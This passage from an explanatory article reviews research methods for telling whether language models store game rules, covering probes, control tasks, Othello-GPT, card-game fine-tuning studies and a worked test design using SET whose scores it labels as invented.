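Świechowski and colleagues found invented rules even in the answers of the two strongest models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Their clearest case is a game called Farmers. In the formal language, anything that the rules don't carry over to the next turn disappears. The description of Farmers lacks two of these carry-over rules, apparently by mistake, so a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kinds. The game is still playable, but the models behaved as if the missing rules were there and let the player keep everything. Gemini 2.5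 Pro didn't mention the omission until the researchers asked it directly whether the description contained mistakes.

In another game, Battlebrushes, pieces can move only in the four main directions, but the models sometimes suggested diagonal moves. That may be an error in reading the rules, because the description defines adjacent squares and legal moves separately. In small versions of checkers, the models still kept a record of the white squares, although the rules no longer included one.

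A rule the model invents can be evidence of stored knowledge if it matches the real game and would be hard to guess. If a tester describes a disguised version of chess but leaves out castling, and the model castles correctly anyway, it has almost certainly drawn on stored knowledge of chess. The repair in Farmers is much weaker evidence, because someone who had never seen the game would also expect farmers to keep their goods.

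## Reading stored knowledge from the model's internal activity

Every test in the previous section relies on what the model writes. If the weights are public, researchers can also record the vectors a model computes while answering and check what information they contain. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes one of these vectors as input. Probes have found facts that models almost never state, but a probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to stored knowledge.

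### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's vectors distinguish right answers to factual questions from wrong ones.

1. The researcher runs the model on, say, 2,000 pairs of a question and an answer, and saves one vector from each run. It is usually the vector for the last token at a chosen layer. Papers call these saved vectors activations.
2. The researcher labels each vector 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.
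3. A standard fitting program finds the classifier that best reproduces the labels.
4. The researcher tests the classifier on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The classifier turns a vector h into a probability that the answer is right:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single number, and w·h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. With h = (2, −1), w = (0.5, −1) and b = −1, w·h + b = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so p is 0.73 and the probe classifies the answer as right. Real vectors have thousands of entries. Fitting the probe changes w and b but not the model's own weights.

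This probe is linear because it only multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, can find information that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activity.

### When the probe learns the task

A probe trains on many labelled examples, so it may learn to solve the task from other information in the vectors, even if the model has not computed the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this risk in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an older language model. For a control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them.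 Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task alone, but the control task shows that the large nonlinear probe could have reached a similar score mostly by memorising words.

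When selectivity is low, the information may still be in the vectors, but we can't tell what the probe has used (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels measure the probe alone. A vector that makes a word easy to identify also makes that word's random label easy to learn, so a high control score partly reflects the vector.

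A control task has to test for the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether inserting a vector from a chain of thought into another run will recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

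Another precaution is to test the probe on facts that its training data does not contain in any form. If a training question is about Ada's husband, Ben, a test question about Ben's wife covers the same fact.

Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the vector and watch the output. For example, when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened Gemma's "unknown" feature, the model began to refuse to answer.

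### What the prompt puts into the vectors

These precautions don't help if the prompt contains the information being tested. If a prompt states the rule of SET, the model's vectors carry the text of that rule, so a probe can detect it there whether or not the weights stored it. Even a network with random weights passes on some of its input.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is how well simple parts of the input predict the target without the model. The ceiling is how well the full input can predict it. The probe's result is then

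(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, Garg probed small transformers that combine the results of several studies. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The probe recovered 78% of the available range before the data changed and 82% after, even though its score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The range itself had narrowed, with the ceiling falling from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rising from 0.01 to 0.09, so the lower score is not evidence that the model lost information.

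Garg also re-examined published claims that language models represent geography, truth, an Othello board and the demographics of their users. Some claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained the results behind others. If a prompt states a game's rule, for example, the text alone is enough to get the maximum score, so a probe of the model's internal activity can't improve on it.

### Facts a model ranks first but never writes

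In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models store more facts than they express. They take a list of correct and incorrect candidate answers to a question and apply a method that scores each one. They define knowledge, K, as the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score.

Take the question of where Oasis played its first gig, with made-up scores:

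| Candidate | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The Boardwalk | yes | 0.9 |
| The Haçienda | no | 0.7 |
| The Boardwalk club, Manchester | yes | 0.6 |
| Knebworth | no | 0.3 |
| Maine Road | no | 0.1 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. The only pair in the wrong order is the Haçienda and the longer name of the Boardwalk, so K = 5/6 = 0.83. Knowledge is perfect when K is 1.

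The researchers calculated K with several scoring methods. Two used the probability that the model would generate the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. For another, the researchers showed the model a candidate answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of "correct". They call these methods external because they use the model's output probabilities. The internal method was a linear probe on the model's vector for the question and candidate answer together. They say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than any external method.

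The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the dataset's answer if it was not among them. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. They trained the probe on separate questions, filtered to exclude facts that appeared in the test.

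K was higher with the probe than with the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For example, if K were 0.5 with the best external method, a relative gap of 40% would mean a K of 0.7 with the probe.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required the model to give the true answer a probability below 1%.

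One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in its 1,000 attempts. K was 0.375 using generation probability, 0.625 using the model's own judgment of each candidate, and 1 using the probe.

Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates.

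### Whether the knowledge is really hidden

*Inside-Out* drew all thousand samples for each question from one prompt. The question had a single wording, and the models had to reply with just the answer. The true answers that never appeared might well appear if the models had to continue a Wikipedia passage, as in the tests of Calderon and colleagues, or if they could reason in writing first, as in *Thinking to Recall*, a later study with the same first author.

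"Never generated" means never generated from that prompt, so finding these facts may not require a probe. Asking the models the 9% of questions again with more context could largely settle whether it does.

The probe could also learn partly to recognise the dataset's wording, because every correct answer in its training data matched that wording exactly and was the model's most probable answer, while the wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2. This would favour the true answers that the researchers added by hand. A baseline given only the text of the candidate answers would show how much this affects the results.

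Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most "hidden" knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Ranking conclusions by the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", which needs no probe, was correct 89% of the time.

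The model was too strongly biased toward answering "yes". Adjusting the threshold between the two answers, using a single number fitted on other problems, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's ranking was only slightly better than the output scores' ranking (0.989 against 0.980).

This doesn't explain the probe's advantage in *Inside-Out*. Moving a threshold changes every candidate's score by the same amount, so it can't change their ranking or K. *Inside-Out* also compared the probe with the model's own judgment of each candidate, which is close to the yes-or-no score. That judgment was the best external method in every setting, and the probe still beat it. The tasks also differ, since the logic premises were in the prompt and the facts about Volvo were not. Still, the logic results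 are a good reason to check output scores before concluding that a probe has found something they miss.

Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted whether the conclusions were right at least as well as the models' vectors did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Wrong company names are harder to recognise by appearance, so the finding may apply only partly to them.

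A probe may also detect how hard a question is, which has little to do with a particular model's memory. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own vectors or those of another model given the same question. The other model's vectors usually worked about as well. The models tended to get the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones, so signs that one model would succeed also predicted the other's success.

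Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own vectors now had an advantage of around 5% for facts, which appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, but no advantage for mathematics. These results fit the idea that recall depends on what a particular model has stored, though the advantage is small. The probes used only the question, so they don't directly test the ranking of candidate answers in *Inside-Out*.

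### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random but legal games, written as lists of moves. They did not give it the rules or show it a board. After training, it proposed an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before.

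Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the network. Its error rate on games that included that move was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives the error rate at the best layer.

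| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The trained network, rather than the nonlinear probe, seems to do most of the computation needed to get the board from the moves. If the probe did most of it, a nonlinear probe should also clearly beat a linear one on the untrained network, whose vectors carry information about the moves too. It did hardly better.

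To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its vectors in small steps until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal move as an error. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 for boards that no legal game can reach.

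*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that a linear probe is enough if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. Earlier linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the squares by colour. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for colour has to combine whether a square is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and report that these models also learned the layout of the board.

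Critics have objected more to the conclusion that the network understands the game than to the probe scores. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compares a version trained on random games with one trained on championship games. Both do well on next-move tests and board probes. But the championship version usually fails to treat two openings that lead to the same board as equivalent, and it starts making illegal moves as soon as the researchers force it away from the moves it would normally make. The version trained on random games handles both tests almost perfectly.

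*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that a decoded board lacks the mechanism that generates the moves. That is true, since the board is a state and not a rule. But the list of moves doesn't record which discs have changed colour, so a network that tracks the board must have something in its weights that computes the flips. It could be one general procedure or many local rules of thumb. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for this machinery more directly, by searching for single neurons whose activity follows a rule about the board.

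### Good estimates and poor moves

Othello-GPT is tiny and plays only one game. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) applied similar methods to three general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They used games that hide something from the player, such as the opponent's strategy in a repeated two-choice game, the opponents' cards in a version of poker, or the secret word in a party game called The Chameleon.

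The prompts contained the rules and the full history of play. Linear probes estimated the hidden quantity from the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. The researchers also asked the models for the same estimates in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' stated estimates in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

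To check that the probes weren't doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of classifier to the raw game information from the prompt. This classifier did nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is nearly a count of past moves. For the opponent's type and the game's theoretical equilibrium, it did little better than chance. The models had evidently computed something from the prompt, but these results don't show whether their weights held the rules of poker.

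The estimates became less reliable when the models had to combine several steps, much as in the chained questions on stored facts. The models also adjusted their estimates too little as a game went on.

In the two-choice games, the researchers calculated the best move against the opponent's strategy as estimated by the probe. Playing that move would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama, it would have captured 96.2% of the possible improvement, while Llama's own play got only about a third of the way from random to optimal.

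It is tempting to read this as a failure to use a good estimate, but part of the loss must have another cause. The paper's sample prompt offers these payoffs:

| Player's choice | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

B is better whatever the opponent does, so the player doesn't need an estimate. If the four payoffs are independent random numbers, half of all games have a choice that is better whatever the opponent does. Mistakes in those games come from comparing the payoffs badly, or from a bias such as the one the researchers found towards the letter A.

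Interventions gave weaker results than in Othello-GPT. Pushing the vectors towards a different opponent strategy moved the model's play in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the effect was close to chance. The direction a probe finds may be only a small part of what the model uses to choose a move. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' play much more but didn't consistently earn them more points.

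Newer models may have less of this problem. The researchers could compare only GPT-5.4 mini's stated estimates with its moves, because its vectors are not public. The gap between the two mostly disappeared in games with two choices but returned in games with three.

### What a probe for a rule would need

A game state changes from prompt to prompt, so a researcher can label each vector with the state that applies. But the rule of SET is the same in every SET prompt, so all the vectors would have the same label and a classifier would have no classes to separate.

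One solution is to compare games. The prompts could name many card games without describing them, and the probe could predict whether each game has trumps. The researcher would have to train the probe on some games and test it on others, or it could memorise the names. A control task would give each game a random label. The researcher would also need a baseline that uses only the names, since "Knockout Whist" and "German Whist" share a word that reveals the answer. A good result would show that the weights link games with trumps, but not that the model can play by the rule.

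Another option is to probe for a consequence of the rule, such as the colour of the third card in SET. Usefully, a linear probe can't get all nine pairs of given colours right if the vector it reads only records the two colours side by side. In that case, its score for each possible answer is one number for the first colour plus another for the second. Suppose every right answer is replaced with a wrong one, by changing red to green, green to purple and purple to red. Each answer still occurs once in every row and column of the SET table, so the scores of the wrong answers add up to the same total as those of the right answers. If the right answers scored highest for all nine pairs, their total would be higher.

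A linear probe that gets all nine colour pairs right must be using a signal that combines the two colours. Even random weights can produce such a signal, so the researcher should run the same probe on an untrained network and hold out some colour pairs for testing. The prompt must leave out the rule, and a second set of prompts should use an invented name for the game. If the probe detects "green" equally well under the invented name, it has found a general pattern for puzzles of this kind rather than a stored rule of SET.

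If the model is about to write "green" anyway, the probe adds little to what the researcher can learn from the answer. The probe is more informative when the model answers wrongly, but the researcher would still have to show that the model can use the information the probe detects.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable behaviour that holds up under small changes, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. A probe score is evidence only about the first condition. To show that the others hold for SET, a researcher would have to alter the state that seems to hold the rule and find that the model then follows a different rule, such as one requiring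 exactly two cards to match. The model would have to apply the new rule to colour, shape, number and shading, including when the questions are reworded. If only the colour answers changed, the researcher would have found something narrower than the rule.

Even that would not show where the model got the rule. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of internal knowledge rarely check what the model saw in training. When the training text is public, a researcher can search it for the rules of SET. If the rules never appear there, the model must have worked out the rule from something else.

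## Testing whether a model knows a card game

Most studies of language models and card games measure how well the models play. Whether we can infer anything from such a score about the rules stored in a model's weights depends on what the prompt already contained and how much the game rewards skill.

### Doudizhu before and after training

Doudizhu is a popular Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, plays against two farmers. The first player to run out of cards wins for their side. In *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games Through Algorithmic Data Synthesis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA 2 7B, an older open model, on about 1.7 million examples of play generated by game programs. They measured how often the model chose the expert's move, and how often it won as landlord in 100 games against each of two programs, RLCard and the stronger DouZero.

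| Version | Same move as the expert | Wins against RLCard | Wins against DouZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, with worked examples | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| Trained, direct answers | 78% | 78% | 33% |
| Trained, with reasoning steps | 90% | 90% | 41% |

The researchers conclude that the untrained model could not grasp the rules. Poor strategy alone would not explain its score of 0%. A Doudizhu player has about ten legal moves on average, so picking one at random would match the expert's move at least 10% of the time. The untrained model must rarely have produced a recognisable legal move.

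But the model may have failed because it couldn't interpret how the cards were written. The researchers wrote each card as a number, with 14 for an ace, 17 for a two and 30 for the red joker, and the prompt templates in the paper don't explain this code. A model could have been trained on many texts about Doudizhu without learning that 17 means a two. When the researchers replaced each of the untrained model's answers with the possible move most similar to it, the match rate with worked examples doubled to 43% without any change to the model's weights.

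The model learned something useful from training, since the templates contain no rules and it did well in situations it had not seen. It is less clear whether the model learned the rules. DouZero had narrowed the candidate moves in the training data to a few good ones. The paper describes this shortlist both as provided by the researchers and as something the model learns to predict. If the test prompts included the shortlist, the model could often have matched the expert without knowing which moves were legal.

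The same paper has a better test of rules, which uses the board game Go and requires no strategy. The model had to write out the whole board after a given move, with any captured stones removed, and all 361 points had to be right. Accuracy was 0% before training and 99.4% after, although the untrained model may have failed partly because of the format.

The model's direct answers in Doudizhu matched the expert's 78% of the time, so most of what it gained from training was available without written reasoning. The higher score with reasoning came from a separately trained version, whose training examples contained about 2.7 times as much text, including the opponents' likely replies. The eight-point advantage against DouZero could also be chance, because the margin of error with only 100 games per pairing is about 13 points. In its reasoning, the model predicted the opponents' play correctly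 only 39% of the time.

### Transfer between eight games

In *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025), Wang, Bie and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on eight games: Doudizhu, Guandan, Riichi Mahjong, Uno, gin rummy and three forms of poker. Every prompt stated the rules and listed the legal moves, so a model could improve just by choosing better from the list.

The researchers also tested each model on the seven games it had not trained on. Guandan resembles Doudizhu but is more complex. Training on Guandan helped with Doudizhu, but training on Doudizhu hardly helped with Guandan. The table shows win rates, which for Guandan are the share of rounds won.

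| Model | Doudizhu, untrained | Doudizhu, after Guandan training | Guandan, untrained | Guandan, after Doudizhu training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.7% | 29.4% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 46.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM4 9B | 13.1% | 44.7% | 0% | 1% |

Training on any of the three poker games generally helped with the other two. Wang, Bie and colleagues infer that how much transfers depends largely on how similar the rules are. The pattern fits, but similar strategies also work in games with similar rules, and the prompts supplied the rules, so the models may have transferred strategy instead. If similarity were all that mattered, training on Doudizhu should also have helped with Guandan. It didn't, but Guandan may be too hard for partial knowledge to win any rounds.

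The poker results suggest that much of what transferred was strategy. Leduc hold'em is a simplified poker with a six-card deck of two kings, two queens and two jacks. Qwen trained only on Leduc averaged 7.58 points in no-limit Texas hold'em, nearly as many as the version trained on that game (7.75) and far more than the untrained model (1.25). It can't have learned about straights and flushes from a six-card deck, so it more likely learned a way of betting that also worked in the larger game, where the opponent played at random.

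A model's win rate can also depend on its role, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of how well the model knows the rules. After Doudizhu training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen won 85.8% of its games as landlord but 57.0% as a farmer. The smaller Qwen won 82.8% and 78.4%. Both roles use the same rules for combining and beating cards, so the larger model's weakness as a farmer is unlikely to come from not knowing them. The researchers suspect the training data, because they kept both farmers' moves whenever the farmers won, even if one of them had played badly.

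### What fine-tuning can show about the weights

If a model answers questions about a game's rules better after fine-tuning, and the prompt never states the rules, that is good evidence that the rules have entered its weights. The tester should use the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same number of examples from an unrelated game. If the second copy improves just as much, the first copy's gain came from learning the format.

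The model may also have memorised its training examples. The 81 cards of SET form only 1,080 SETs, few enough for a model to store one by one. A tester who fine-tunes on SET should therefore keep some cards out of every training example and use them only in the test.

Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025), in *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning*, held out whole rulesets instead. They asked models whether a move in a variant of solitaire was valid, why, and what the cards would look like afterwards. Fine-tuning improved results on both the rulesets in the training data and the held-out ones. Memorised rulings from one variant can't easily explain the improvement on held-out rulesets, unless the variants share most of their rules. It suggests that the models became better at working with rules in general, which is different from storing the rules of one game.

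*Solitaire Game Description Language (SGDL)*, the code's documentation, describes a program that makes half of its sampled moves invalid by default. The program does not always take its valid examples from the moves a game-playing bot chose, because a model that had learned to recognise good moves could then appear to recognise legal ones.

A study of chess comes closer to showing that a model has stored a game's rules. *Out-of-Distribution Study of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* tested a network of 270 million parameters trained to imitate standard chess play. The network consistently made legal moves in positions that had not appeared in its training, so it can't have relied only on remembered ones.

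None of this shows what a model knew before fine-tuning. If a few dozen examples produce a large gain, the rules may have been in the weights already, and the examples only made them easier to recall. A gain that takes 1.7 million examples is more likely to be new knowledge. Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge the model already had. After its Doudizhu training, LLaMA 2 7B's accuracy on a set of questions about dates fell from 60.4% to 22.8%.

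### A rule in the prompt that models rarely used

In Exploding Kittens, a player who draws an Exploding Kitten loses unless they hold a Defuse card. Players can also owe extra turns, which are dangerous because each turn usually means drawing a card. A player who owes turns can play an Attack card to pass them all to the opponent and add two more. This move, called stacking, is one of the strongest in the game.

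In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) had two open models play over 4,000 games each, mostly against agents trained by playing one another. Gemma 4 31B chose an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and Qwen3 30B never did. These counts give almost no evidence of whether the models knew the rules, because the prompt listed the legal moves.

The prompt also stated the stacking rule word for word. The trained agents stacked 31.9% of their Attacks, but Gemma stacked only 3.7% and Qwen 0.6%. Even players that moved at random stacked 5.5 to 6.8%.

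Ananda Kumar concludes that the models know the rule but rarely use it. The evidence that they rarely use it is strong, though the percentages partly depend on how often each player owed turns. Gemma made 104 of its 246 stacked Attacks in its 200 games against the random player, which attacked often. It would be fairer to measure how many of its chances to stack each player took.

The first half rests on the assumption that the models understood the prompt. One way to check is to ask them how many turns the opponent must take if a player who owes two turns plays an Attack. A model that correctly answers four but still doesn't stack has a problem with strategy, while one that answers two has misread or ignored the rule.

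### Hidden rules in poker and blackjack

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, withheld the rules of games based on poker, blackjack, dice and chess, and asked models to work them out from records of play. A typical poker record contained 12 hands and their results. Some rules were ordinary, such as three of a kind beating two pairs, but others were invented. In poker, cards of alternating colours counted as a straight, and in blackjack, a prime total won even if it was over 21.

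Most models scored above 90% on the ordinary rules, but they may have recalled these rules rather than inferred them from the records. The cards and results make poker easy to recognise, and one sample record names the winning hand as a pair of threes. Models could rely less on recall for the invented rules, and they scored much lower on them.

The four reasoning models did consistently worse on the invented rules than the four that answered without reasoning. For one invented chess rule, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o scored 55 to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. However, the two groups were different models, and not always of similar size. The researchers compared DeepSeek-V3 with a much smaller, 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

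Jin and colleagues then gave the reasoning models a fixed outline, worked examples and a limit of 1,000 tokens. Their scores on the invented rules rose, and in most games they overtook the models that didn't reason. Unguided reasoning had apparently been the problem. In blackjack, the researchers blamed 32 of DeepSeek-R1's 60 errors on unnecessary arithmetic and 13 on made-up rules. It was reasonable to look for arithmetic, though, since one of the hidden rules was about prime numbers.

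These results concern rules that a model has to infer, so they don't conflict with the finding that reasoning helps models recall stored facts.

### A complete test on SET

The following test combines the main comparisons for a single game. It is an illustration, and all its scores are invented.

The tester shows the model three cards and asks whether they form a SET. The model has to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning steps or worked examples, and each question starts a new conversation. Each condition has 200 questions. In half of them, the cards form a SET. The other half are near misses, which the tester makes by changing one value on one card of a different SET. The tester spreads these changes evenly over colour, shape, number and shading, and skips any that would make two cards identical.

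In the disguised conditions, the cards become parcels with a weight, a material, a stamp and a destination, and a SET is called a "trell". The altered rule, taken from Wu and colleagues, requires exactly two cards to show the same number of symbols.

| Condition | Right answers | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 180 of 200 | 90% | 86–94% |
| Disguised, no rules | 104 of 200 | 52% | 45–59% |
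| Disguised, with rules | 176 of 200 | 88% | 83–93% |
| Named, with one altered rule | 122 of 200 | 61% | 54–68% |
| Disguised, with the same altered rule | 170 of 200 | 85% | 80–90% |

For the last two conditions, the tester uses only questions on which the old and new rules disagree. For example, three cards with one red solid oval, two green solid ovals and three purple solid ovals, respectively, form a SET under the ordinary rule but not under the altered one. If the third card has two ovals instead of three, the cards form a SET under the altered rule but not under the ordinary one.

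**Name only and disguised without rules.** The drop from 90% to 52% suggests that the model has information about SET in its weights and uses it when it sees the familiar version. General knowledge of such puzzles can't explain the 90%, because it would have helped with the parcels too. But the disguise changes both the name and the cards. To find out which change matters, the tester could describe the real cards under an invented name. The word "set" is a hint, since in many card games it means a group of matching cards.

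When SET cards are disguised as parcels, the model's score rises from 52% to 88% once the prompt states the rules. The model can evidently judge parcels, so it did badly without the rules because it either didn't know them or didn't connect the parcels with SET. A control text as long as the rules would show whether the longer prompt contributed to the improvement.

The model also does about as well from memory (90%) as when it reads a disguised version of the rule (88%), so it probably remembers more about SET than a few loose associations.

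**The altered rule, named and disguised.** The model scores 85% when the altered rule is disguised as a problem about parcels, so the rule isn't too hard for it. It scores only 61% when the prompt uses the name SET. The 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points and is very unlikely to be chance. The familiar rule evidently interferes with the one in the prompt, which is further evidence that the model has stored the familiar rule.

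The 61% doesn't reveal how often the model used the old rule. Suppose it applies the new rule with 85% accuracy on some questions and the old rule with 90% accuracy on the rest. When it uses the old rule, it is right only by mistake, 10% of the time. If s is the share of questions on which it uses the new rule, then

0.85s + 0.10(1 − s) = 0.61

which gives s = 0.68, so the model would be using the old rule on about a third of the questions. But if it guesses whenever it doesn't apply the new rule, 0.10 becomes 0.50 and s is only 0.31. It would then be guessing on more than two thirds of them. Repeating the questions may help to distinguish these cases, since guesses tend to vary.

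### How precise the scores are

With n questions and a share p of right answers, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model answers 61% of 200 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.61 × 0.39/200) = 0.0345. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.068, or about 7 points either way. The 95% interval runs from 54% to 68%, so the model did better than the 50% expected from guessing, though perhaps not by much.

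Halving the margin of error would take four times as many questions. Asking the same 200 questions four times would not halve it, because repeated answers about the same cards are not independent.

### Why half the right answers should be "no"

Three cards drawn at random form a SET once in 79 draws on average. If the tester used random cards, 200 questions would include two or three SETs, and always answering "no" would score 98.7%, higher than a model that answered correctly 90% of the time on both SETs and other groups. On the balanced questions, always answering "no" scores 50%, while the other model still scores 90%.

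Even in a balanced test, the total score can hide a bias toward one answer. A model could score 52% by getting 52 of the SETs and 52 of the near misses right, or by answering "no" almost every time and getting 8 SETs and 96 near misses right. The tester should therefore report the scores for SETs and near misses separately.

Questions about the altered rule should also be balanced between "yes" and "no" answers. A model that always says "no" then scores 50%, while one that always follows the ordinary rule scores 0%. If most of the correct answers were "yes", a model that tends to say "no" would appear to be following the ordinary rule.

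### Adding reasoning and worked examples

The tester can repeat all five conditions with reasoning switched on, using the same model and questions. This avoids the problem in the Doudizhu and hidden-rule studies, which compared different models or differently trained versions.

If the name-only score rises from 90% to nearly 100%, most of the earlier errors were probably slips in comparing the cards. If the score with the named, altered rule rises to match the score with the disguised rule, writing out the new rule was enough to overcome the old one. If the gap remains, the old rule interferes even when the model reasons in writing.

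A higher score on the parcels without rules would need to be checked against what the model wrote. It may have written that four attributes with three values each resemble SET. In that case it recalled the rule, and the disguise prevented this only when the model answered directly. If it never mentions SET, it may have guessed a natural rule for such puzzles.

Adding eight worked examples to the prompt, four with the answer "yes" and four with "no", would give the model a chance to infer the rule for parcels. If its score rose from 52% to 75%, for example, that would show that it can learn from examples, but wouldn't show whether it had already stored the rule. When the prompt gives only the game's name, adding examples mainly tests whether the model understood the answer format. If the score stays near 90%, the model already understood what kind of answer the tester wanted.

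The near misses also help detect copying. If one example is a SET and the question contains the same cards with one value changed, a model that copies the answer of the most similar example will wrongly answer "yes". When the rule is altered, examples solved by the new rule may make the model less likely to apply the old one. The tester should report results with these examples separately, because the model could be following the examples and ignoring the stated rule.

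### Changes for an obscure game

If a game has only one rule sheet online, a model given only the game's name will most likely score close to 50%. Models often fail to recall rare facts they have stored, so the tester should also have the model continue the opening of the rule sheet and answer the questions with reasoning. The model is likely to have nothing stored about the game only if it fails these tests too.

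A good score is also ambiguous, because an obscure game usually resembles a better-known one. The questions should focus on rules that differ from those of similar games. For example, a single two beats a single ace in Doudizhu, but twos are normally the lowest cards in Guandan. Guandan also ranks cards of the current "level" above aces. If a model says that a two beats an ace in a Guandan round at level 6, it may be using the Doudizhu rule. Arbitrary details, such as the hand size or the points for a bonus, are also hard to guess.

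The tester also needs a newly invented game for comparison, one that no model can have read about, with a plausible name and rules of similar difficulty. Świechowski and colleagues described their games by 40 structural features and related these to accuracy. A similar list could help the tester match the invented game to the real one. If the model scores 65% on the real game and 63% on the invented one, it is probably guessing from the name and from what card games are usually like.

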